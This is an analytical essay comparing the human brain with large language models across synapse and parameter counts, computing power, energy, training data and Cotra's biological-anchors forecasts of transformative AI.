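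Both results are probably too high, because they treat all neurons alike. Most neurons in the cerebellum are granule cells, which receive only about four inputs each. The cerebellum also has some 15 million Purkinje cells, which may receive 100,000 inputs or more each, but they add only a few trillion synapses. Sampling the cortex directly gives lower totals. Pakkenberg and colleagues (2003) estimated that it contains about 150 trillion synapses. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues found roughly 150 million synapses in about a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that density the whole cortex, which has a volume of about 500,000 cubic millimetres, would contain 75 trillion. The usual range for the whole brain, 10^14 to 10^15, is reasonable, but the lower end is better supported.

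### The sizes of models

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The largest models with published sizes now have between one and three trillion. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) described it as the largest publicly downloadable model released up to then.

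The French company Mistral's Large 3 model has 675 billion parameters (Mistral, 2025). Large 4 followed in October 2026 with 1.05 trillion, of which 49 billion are active, according to the documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose the sizes of their leading models, so larger ones may well exist.

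The last two columns divide 10^14 and 10^15 synapses by each model's parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Synapses per parameter | Synapses per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 570–5,700 | 570–5,700 |
| Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | 675 billion | 41 billion | 150–1,500 | 2,400–24,000 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 36–360 | 960–9,600 |
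| Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 95–950 | 2,000–20,000 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 91–910 | 1,800–18,000 |

The brain therefore has roughly 100 to 1,000 synapses for each parameter in Mistral Large 4, and about twenty times as many for each active parameter. The higher ratio is misleading because it compares the parameters a model uses for one token with every synapse in the brain, even though most of the brain is fairly quiet at any moment. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003, from the energy that spikes use, that possibly fewer than 1% of the neurons in the cortex can be highly active at once. If we count only 1% of the synapses, the brain has 20 to 200 for each active parameter in Large 4, a smaller ratio than the one between the totals.

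Active parameters are also a poor guide to ability. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters for every token, whereas Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. By this measure, models are further from the brain than they were in 2020, even though they have gone from continuing text to completing tasks that take people hours.

### Bits per synapse and per parameter

A synapse could hold more or less information than a parameter. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated how much information a synapse holds, using electron-microscope images of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They looked for pairs of synapses that the same nerve fibre had formed on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in a pair had received the same signals, so any difference in their sizes showed how imprecisely the brain sets synapse size.

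The paired synapses were nearly the same size, while sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of about 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range could include 26 distinguishable sizes, so one synapse can store up to about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). The estimate depends on a small number of pairs and uses a synapse's size as a measure of its strength. Later work from the same group found fewer distinguishable sizes in a neighbouring region.

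Developers usually store a parameter in 16 bits, as the K2 Team did, but it rarely needs that many. SemiAnalysis lists Kimi K3's format as MXFP4, which takes about 4 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models like GPT can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. A parameter and a synapse's strength therefore seem to hold similar amounts of information.

The brain also stores information in which neurons are connected. In a transformer, the developers fix the pattern of connections in advance and training sets only their strengths. In the brain, synapses form and disappear throughout life. Picking one neuron out of the cortex's 16 billion takes 34 bits, so it is tempting to add 34 bits to every synapse. That overstates the information, because the order in which we list a neuron's connections doesn't matter. If a neuron makes k connections among N possible partners,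 the wiring holds about

log₂(e × N / k)

bits per connection, where e is about 2.718. With 7,000 connections and 16 billion possible partners, this is 22.6 bits. Most connections are local, though, and with only a million possible partners it is 8.6 bits.

The table applies these figures to the starting ratio of 100 to 1,000 synapses per parameter.

| What counts as stored in a synapse | If a parameter holds 16 bits | If a parameter holds 4 bits |
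|---|---|---|
| Strength only (4.7 bits) | 30–300 | 120–1,200 |
| Strength and local wiring (13.3 bits) | 80–830 | 330–3,300 |
| Strength and wiring across the cortex (27.3 bits) | 170–1,700 | 680–6,800 |

The figures for wiring are upper limits, because some of the wiring follows general rules of development, such as which types of cell connect to which, and some may be accidental. If a neuron could have connected to either of two neighbours with the same result, connecting to the first stored nothing useful.

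### Computation within a single neuron

A unit in an artificial network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a parameter, and applies a simple function to the sum. Real neurons are more complicated, because signals interact in the cell's branches. To measure how much this matters, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) used a detailed computer simulation of one type of cell from a rat's cortex. They trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the simulated cell would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to imitate the cell well.

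Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, whose response to a signal depends on the voltage around them. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Their deep network had millions of parameters, while the simulated cell had about 1,300 inputs. If every neuron in the brain counted as that many parameters, the ratio of 100 to 1,000 would grow by a factor of a thousand or more. But the number of parts needed to imitate something depends on which parts one uses. A brain would need a great many neurons to imitate a pocket calculator, for example. In 2023, Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters, or fewer than eight per input, by designing an artificial neuron with a slowly fading memory.

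Even a factor of eight may be too high for estimating how much a brain can learn. Cells of the same type may process their inputs in much the same way, in which case each cell doesn't have to learn the processing separately. The branches would then add to the brain's computation, which matters for estimates in FLOP/s, but add little to what it stores. This correction therefore multiplies the ratio by between one and eight.

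### Redundancy

Brains and language models both contain parts they can function without. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh set about half the parameters in some very large language models to zero, with little effect on the loss. Excluding such parameters from the count would roughly double the number of synapses per parameter.

The brain has redundant parts too. Bartol's paired synapses were so alike that each pair held little more information than one synapse would. Children lose a large share of their cortical synapses as they grow up, while their abilities improve. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman who had been born without a cerebellum, the structure that normally holds four fifths of the brain's neurons. She had moderate problems with movement and mild mental impairment, but she could walk and talk and had a daughter.

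A brain may also have to learn many copies of something that an artificial network stores once. Each patch of the visual cortex handles its own part of the visual field, so it needs its own synapses to detect edges there. The image classifier AlexNet has about 35,000 parameters in its first layer and applies the same ones at 3,025 positions in the image. A brain that used separate synapses at each position would need about 105 million. Transformers similarly reuse their parameters for every token. This reuse lowers the effective ratio of synapses to parameters, but nobody knows by how much for the brain as a whole, since most of it does not process images.

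Comparing language models with only the brain's language regions is too generous to the models. Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two classical language regions, take up perhaps 6% of the cortex, and counting the same share of the brain's synapses would cut the ratio of synapses to parameters by a factor of about 17. But understanding a sentence about a kitchen also depends on what the rest of the brain has learned about kitchens. Language models also write programs and solve mathematical problems, which people don't do with those two regions alone.

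Multiplying together the corrections most favourable to the brain raises the upper estimate from 1,000 to about 100,000. These corrections are wiring across the whole cortex, 4-bit parameters, eight parameters per synapse and a model with half its parameters removed. If we instead count only the synapses' strengths, use 16-bit parameters and include only the language regions, the lower estimate falls from 100 to about 2.

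The brain is ahead in both cases, but Mistral Large 4 could be anywhere from one to 17 doublings behind it. Published model sizes grew sixteenfold between GPT-3 and Kimi K3, doubling about every year and a half. At that rate, closing the gap would take two to 25 years. Premise 1 of the argument from the brain, without the word "vastly", is therefore probably true of stored information, but the comparison is far too uncertain to show that human-level AI is a long way off.

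### Elephants, whales and bees

The argument also needs premise 2, that human-level ability requires complexity comparable to the brain's. If more units reliably meant more intelligence, we would expect to see this in animals. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that African elephants have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as humans. Elephants are clever, but they aren't three times as intelligent as people. About 251 billion of their neurons are in the cerebellum, which the researchers suggest may be related to special abilities in sensing and movement. The rest of the elephant brain has only about 6 billion, compared with 16 billion in the human cortex alone.

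The rule still seems to fail if we count only neurons in the cortex. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons there, roughly twice the human number. Pilot whales may be more intelligent than we can tell, since they have no hands and live in the sea, where we find it hard to test them. But the more natural conclusion is that the organisation of neurons matters as well as their number.

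Neuron counts explain some things that brain weight doesn't. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that a raven, whose brain weighs about 14 grams, has about as many neurons in its forebrain as a capuchin monkey has in its cortex, although the monkey's brain is several times heavier. This may partly explain why ravens do as well as monkeys on some reasoning tests. Among humans, brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation in intelligence test scores, based on a correlation of 0.24 in a 2015 analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues.

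Artificial networks don't need a fixed number of parameters for a given ability either. According to DeepMind's formula for loss, a model with 35 billion parameters can reach the same loss as one with 70 billion if it trains on about 1.7 times as much text. So even if a brain needs 100 trillion synapses for human-level ability, an artificial system trained differently might need far fewer parameters.

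A honeybee has about a million neurons. About 150,000 of them are in its mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain most involved in learning and memory. If each of those has 7,000 synapses, a figure borrowed from humans, we can estimate that the bee has about a billion synapses. Counting each parameter as one synapse, GPT-3 would be the size of 175 bees, Kimi K3 the size of 2,800, and the human cortex the size of about 150,000.

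GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which bees cannot do. But a bee can find its way home over several kilometres, direct other bees to flowers by dancing, and land on a petal moving in the wind. GPT-3 could do none of this, and it would not have learned to fly from text alone, even with more parameters.

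## Comparing computing power: operations per second and training

Counts of synapses and parameters leave out how often a system uses each of them. A synapse that passes on one signal every ten seconds accounts for fewer operations than a parameter that a chip multiplies fifty times a second. Forecasters have therefore usually compared brains and machines by operations per second. If matching a brain took more computing power than anyone could buy, the argument from the brain would be much stronger.

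The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a brain can do. Asking how many FLOP/s the brain "equals" is a different question, and it may have no answer. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. One can work out how many bricks would do the steel's job, though a better design might need far fewer. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge equals.

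### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the work of imitating the signals between cells. As he sets it out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), the main sum is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse.

The total is 10^13 FLOP/s with 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike, and 10^17 FLOP/s with 10^15 synapses, 1 spike per second and 100 FLOP per spike. One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total, and the higher estimate uses 100 to allow for complications. The computer also has to calculate whether each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper figure is enough to run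 a standard set of equations describing the electrical currents through a cell's membrane, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detail than necessary.

Brains also learn, and they send signals by means other than spikes, such as slow-acting chemicals and cells that aren't neurons. Carlsmith guesses that learning fits within the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow, but he calls this a significant source of uncertainty. He expects the other signals to add little because they are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. A chemical that changes a neuron's behaviour over ten seconds may matter a great deal to the brain, but a computer simulating its effect wouldn't have to update it often.

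Carlsmith's range could be too low if single neurons are hard to imitate. The previous section described the deep networks that Beniaguev and colleagues used to imitate one cell. Carlsmith notes that these networks could imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10^10 per neuron. But Spieler and colleagues later imitated the same cell with fewer than 10,000 parameters. If a computer uses each parameter once every millisecond, at 2 FLOP each time, that is at most 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 3 × 10^17 for the cortex's 16 billion neurons. This is slightly above Carlsmith's range but thousands of times below 10^21.

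The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up the computing power they need to the whole brain. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated that the retina's work takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is between 10^3 and 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, energy use or something else, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it also does other things, such as anticipating where a moving object will be. Newer networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which implies 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain.

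Carlsmith also made this kind of estimate for vision. A network called EfficientNet-B2 sorts an image into one of 1,000 categories using 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. If matching people fully would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, then the task uses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain. The whole brain would therefore need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls two of these inputs "very made-up", and other choices gave him estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

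The limit method uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least

k × T × ln 2

joules of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ideal computer with the same power supply could therefore perform about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased eight bits, or 10^19 if it wasted as many bits as today's chip designs.

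This is not a strict upper limit on what a computer would need, because the brain may not erase bits the way a chip does, and in theory a long computation can erase very few. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that a computer would need more, mainly because the brain seems to spend far more energy per useful operation than the physical minimum. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a nerve fibre, which uses energy along its whole length to carry a spike even though carrying a signal computes nothing.

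The communication method estimates how much the brain computes from how much information it moves. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly, and the two attempts he cites disagree. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, estimated that the brain moves information no faster than a V100, a $10,000 chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead uses a measure of how fast a computer can search a network by following its connections. If each spike crossing a synapse counts as following one connection, the brain follows 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 per second. Top supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each connection they can follow per second. At that ratio, the brain would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But engineers built those machines largely for arithmetic, and there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio in a brain.

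Carlsmith concluded that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a plausible range for the computing power needed to match the human brain's abilities. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is required. He warned that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures. His estimates also assume the right software, which he said "may be very hard to create", and without it a computer that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would not have human abilities.

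### Byrnes's lower estimate

Byrnes thinks 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound. He starts with Carlsmith's calculation but uses 10^14 synapses, the better-supported end of the range. He also prefers the lower spike rate and allows only 1 FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

Byrnes then argues that even this is too high, because engineers who understood the brain's methods wouldn't need to imitate its neurons. His best example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating the console perfectly required a PC running at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times faster, but PCs running at 25 megahertz could play its games with small imperfections. He suggests that understanding the brain's methods might similarly reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 100, but admits that he gives no justification for that number.

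An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a PC with one of these cards could run, at human speed, an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumed that people already knew how to build such an AI and had spent a few years making it efficient, so his estimate doesn't predict when anyone will build one.

The strongest objection concerns memory. A chip must fetch numbers from memory before calculating with them, and Jacob Cannell, quoted by Byrnes, points out that recent graphics chips can perform about a thousand operations in the time they take to fetch one byte. In the brain, synapses both store information and compute with it, so the information doesn't have to travel to a separate processor. Carlsmith's report mentions an earlier attempt to simulate a whole brain in which the computer couldn't store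 the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths and had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every step.

Storing 4.7 bits for each of 10^14 synapses would take nearly 60 terabytes, the combined memory of about 2,400 RTX 4090s. Byrnes replied that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests, probably under 10 gigabytes, which one RTX 4090 could read 100 times per second. To support this estimate, he compared what people know with what language models know, and calculated that 10 gigabytes is enough to store 100 bits every second for 25 years.

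In 2024 Byrnes raised this limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. This weakens his case more than he allowed, because a 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and most of the stored knowledge would have to stay in a slower part of the computer. He did not change his probabilities. In the original post he had argued that people use only a small part of what they know at any moment, which is why a hint can bring back a forgotten memory. That would help only if the software could find the right part quickly. His figure is reasonable for arithmetic alone, but his claim about a single gaming PC is much more speculative.

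### Running a model and training one

Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. For each token, it multiplies each of these by a number and adds the result to a total, which takes 2 FLOP. If it writes 50 tokens per second, it uses

49 billion × 2 × 50 ≈ 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s,

plus a smaller amount for attention. This is about 200 times less than 10^15. The ratio between synapses and active parameters was at least 2,000, but the model uses each active parameter 50 times a second, whereas a synapse carries a signal at most about once.

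We can also compare the computation used to train a model with the computation a brain performs as a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. By these estimates, GPT-4's training took about 20 times as much computation as 30 years of brain activity, and Grok 4's took about 500 times as much.

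So the brain is ahead by one measure and behind by the other. The table shows how both results change with the estimate of the brain's computing power.

| FLOP/s for the brain | Brain's speed relative to Mistral Large 4 | GPT-4's training relative to 30 years of a brain | Grok 4's training relative to 30 years of a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 2 times | 2,000 times | 50,000 times |
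| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper bound) | 20 times | 200 times | 5,000 times |
| 10^15 | 200 times | 20 times | 500 times |
| 10^17 (top of Carlsmith's range) | 20,000 times | 0.2 times | 5 times |
| 10^21 | 200 million times | 0.00002 times | 0.0005 times |

Across Carlsmith's plausible range, the brain computes more per second than the model, and Grok 4's training took more computation than a brain's first 30 years. GPT-4's training took more than those 30 years at the low end of the range and less at the high end. At 10^21 operations per second, which Carlsmith thinks unlikely to be necessary, the brain would be far ahead in all three comparisons.

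The speed comparison depends on how fast a developer chooses to run the model. People speak about 2.5 words per second. If the model wrote at that pace, it would use roughly one-fifteenth as much computing power, and the gap would grow to a factor of about 3,000. But 200 copies working on a problem together would use as much computing power as the brain, assuming the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. A model also computes only while reading or writing, whereas the brain spends much of its effort on seeing, moving and keeping the body running.

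The training comparison leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before birth, so 10^24 FLOP understates the computation needed to produce an adult mind. But developers don't have to wait 30 years for a model to train. If Grok 4's training had taken 100 days, the chips would have run at almost 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, as fast as nearly 60,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

Byrnes points out that raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of her work, and that the ratio is far higher for language models. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter for each token, compared with 2 for running, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training the K2 flagship on 17 trillion tokens therefore took as much computation as running it for 51 trillion tokens, or about 32,000 years at 50 tokens per second. Byrnes cites an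 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, that the ratio for a future human-level AI could be several hundred million.

This affects the dangers in the argument from the brain. A company that has just trained such a model has enough computing power to run tens of thousands of equally skilled copies for a year. If the human ratio of 20 applied to AI, there would be fewer copies, but training would take much less computing power. If Byrnes's estimate for a gaming PC also held, people could train human-level AI on hardware nobody could trace. He isn't sure why the ratios differ so much.

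### Energy

A fair comparison of energy use between the brain and an AI model compares running and learning separately. People often contrast the brain's 20 watts with the output of a power station feeding a data centre, but the 20 watts run one brain, while the data centre is training a model or serving millions of users.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, 35 times as much. Across Carlsmith's range, the brain would be between about a third as efficient as the chip and 3,500 times as efficient.

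Running Mistral Large 4 at 50 tokens per second would take 3.5 watts if H100s worked at full speed. They rarely do when generating text, because they spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. At a tenth of full speed, each conversation would take 35 watts. Cooling and other equipment add to this, but a brain also needs a body, and together they use about 100 watts at rest. So a large language model seems to use roughly as much power per conversation as a person does, although the person also uses that power for things other than writing.

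Models use far more energy than brains to learn. A brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. If xAI had trained Grok 4 on H100s at 40% of full speed, the chips would have used about 240 million kilowatt-hours, or some 46,000 times as much. However, a company can train a model once and then copy it, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning. Even a machine that needed a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs only $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

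In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell considers efficiency in energy, space, speed, and the amount of data a system needs to learn something. He points out that the brain's distance from the physical limits matters for forecasts, because if brains used a million times more energy than necessary, chips could eventually be about a million times more energy-efficient than they are.

### Cotra's biological anchors

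Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his figures to predict when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020:

training FLOP = F × H × N.

F is the computation the model needs to do what a person does in one second of thinking. Cotra's central estimate was 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected artificial systems to be less efficient. H is the "effective horizon", roughly how many seconds the model must act before it receives feedback on its performance. For writing grammatical English, H may be about the time one token takes, but for running a company it could be years. N is the number of trials of this length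 that training requires, which Cotra estimated from the model's number of parameters.

If F is 10^16, the horizon H is one second and N is 10^15, training takes 10^31 FLOP. If H is instead 10^7 seconds, about four months, training takes 10^38 FLOP. These two figures were roughly the ends of the range Cotra gave for her median, and she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

She gave the most weight to these estimates, which came in versions with short, medium and long horizons. She also added three other "anchors", which Epoch AI describes as different answers to how much computation went into training the human brain. The genome anchor assumes that a model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The lifetime anchor uses the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, which is close to the 10^24 above. The evolution anchor uses all the computation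 that nervous systems have performed since the first animals with neurons.

The evolution anchor estimates how much computation animals performed over the course of evolution. In a passage that Sempere (2022) quotes in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Cotra assumed that our average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP every second. Over roughly a billion years, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. (Some later accounts give 10^45, but that figure doesn't follow from her numbers.) Sempere objects that copying evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment, so the computation required could be higher.

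Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor. According to Byrnes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, one reason was that it implied a substantial chance that developers could already have trained a transformative model, even after she raised the figure about a thousandfold. Byrnes thought this reasoning was too hasty, because an AI that learned as the brain does might need less data than a deep network. The unadjusted anchor has since failed for ordinary language models. Training GPT-4 took 20 times as much computation as a human lifetime, but the model did not cause a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra's adjusted figure would be about 10^27 FLOP, only twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

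Cotra turned these requirements into dates by estimating how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation needed, computation would get cheaper, and companies would increase their spending. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection and what happened next

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method in his essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected someone to find a new approach that a steady trend of algorithmic improvement couldn't represent. Knowing how much a horse eats wouldn't have helped anyone predict when engineers would build a car. He thought people might eventually fit a general AI onto a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after hundreds of years. If the computing requirement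 can fall that far, the brain's computing power is little help in predicting when people will meet it.

He also argued that AI would arrive early even if existing methods improved slowly. If those methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that Cotra's main mistake was underestimating the growth of "effective" computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He relied on John Crox's 2025 review, which compared the assumptions in a later version of her model with Epoch's data. Cotra had expected effective computing power to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. The physical computation used in training grew by a factor of (coincidentally) 3.6 each year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. A trillionfold increase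 takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but she had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. That is about 68% a year, but she assumed slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers can't optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow test. Alexander explains that progress is often faster on hard problems, where researchers haven't yet found the easy improvements. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

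Crox's recalculation with Epoch's figures predicts general AI in 2030. Alexander treats this as a near success for the method, since it matches what many people in the field now expect. But that is a weak test, because forecasters who use the same data can easily share the same mistake. Nobody will know whether the corrected model is accurate until such AI arrives or fails to arrive.

David Schneider-Joseph pointed out another problem in the comments on Alexander's post, and Alexander repeated it in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated how much less efficient AI would be than the brain partly by comparing machines with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, even though AI algorithms change enormously over that time. If so, the model used 2020 as the starting date for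 an estimate that had little to do with 2020, and correcting the growth rate doesn't fix this.

Alexander also thinks events have favoured Cotra's assumption of smooth progress over Yudkowsky's expectation of a new approach. He treats the shift to long reasoning before answering, around 2024, as a modest change. I think he undersells it, because post-training and reasoning have contributed so much and Cotra's model had no term for computation used when answering. Still, the shift didn't require abandoning language models. Yudkowsky was right that the 2050s were probably too late, but so far that is mostly because the existing approach improved faster than Cotra expected.

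The forecast depends less on the anchors than the argument from the brain would suggest. Alexander reports that keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. If Cotra's estimate of the computation required were a thousand times too low, correcting it would delay the forecast date by about three years at the observed rate of growth, or by more than five at the rate she assumed. Growth could slow if companies run short of money, electricity or ideas, and each thousandfold increase would then take longer.

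## How much experience people and models need in order to learn

Estimates differ on whether the brain has more or less computing power than a model, but by any estimate people need far fewer words to learn from. Children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by age three, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at under 100 million by age 13. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million by college age.

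The K2 flagship's pretraining used 15.1 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, the conversion in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), that comes to

15.1 trillion / 1.3 ≈ 11.6 trillion words.

| Person | Words met so far | K2 pretraining relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old | At most 30–40 million | At least 290,000–390,000 times |
| 13-year-old | Under 100 million | Over 116,000 times |
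| College student | About 350 million | About 33,000 times |

Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 88,000 years to get through it all.

These ratios compare what each learner received, not what each needed. The K2 flagship also learned programming, many languages and a lot of science, which 13-year-olds mostly don't know. Developers keep adding text as long as it improves the model, so the ratio has grown even though models haven't become worse at learning. Warstadt and colleagues described a gap of three or four orders of magnitude for typical models, and the gap for K2 is about five.

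Children also get better at learning as they go. Frank used parents' reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

t^κ,

where t is the child's age. If κ is 1, each word the child hears counts as much as any earlier one, and the odds double when the child's age doubles. Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so the odds grow more than 1,500-fold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

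Frank then trained small GPT-2 networks on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The networks' κ was about 1. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one comes from parents' reports of what their children can say and the other from the probabilities a network assigns to words. But the difference is large, and Frank suggests two plausible reasons for it. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and children use language they already know to work out new words. For example, a child who hears that "the ibex is eating grass" can guess that an ibex is an animal.

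### Models trained on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge is an annual competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The first, in 2023, received 162 models. The training texts included speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. The organisers compared the entries with Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

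| Model | Training text | Grammar (BLiMP) | Understanding (GLUE) | Generalisation (MSGS) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT, smaller category | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| OPT-125M, a next-token baseline | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

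The grammar test consists of pairs of sentences, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. ELC-BERT scored only about three percentage points below people on this test. Without the third test, which checks whether a model generalises from grammatical structure or from superficial features such as word position, Llama 2 would have scored slightly higher overall than ELC-BERT.

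ELC-BERT learned by filling in hidden words with the text on both sides visible, so it isn't a next-token predictor. It also went through its text more than 450 times, processing about 45 billion words in total, several hundred times as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, consider hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child, and the competition now allows about ten. Children replay some memories, but probably not every sentence they have heard.

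The results show that networks can learn most of the grammar in such tests from the amount of language a child gets. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the challenge, agree but note that the networks don't yet do this in a cognitively plausible way. Grammar is only part of language. According to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, even the best early entries failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by age two. Much of the text in a large pretraining run may therefore contribute to knowledge and conversational skill rather than grammar.

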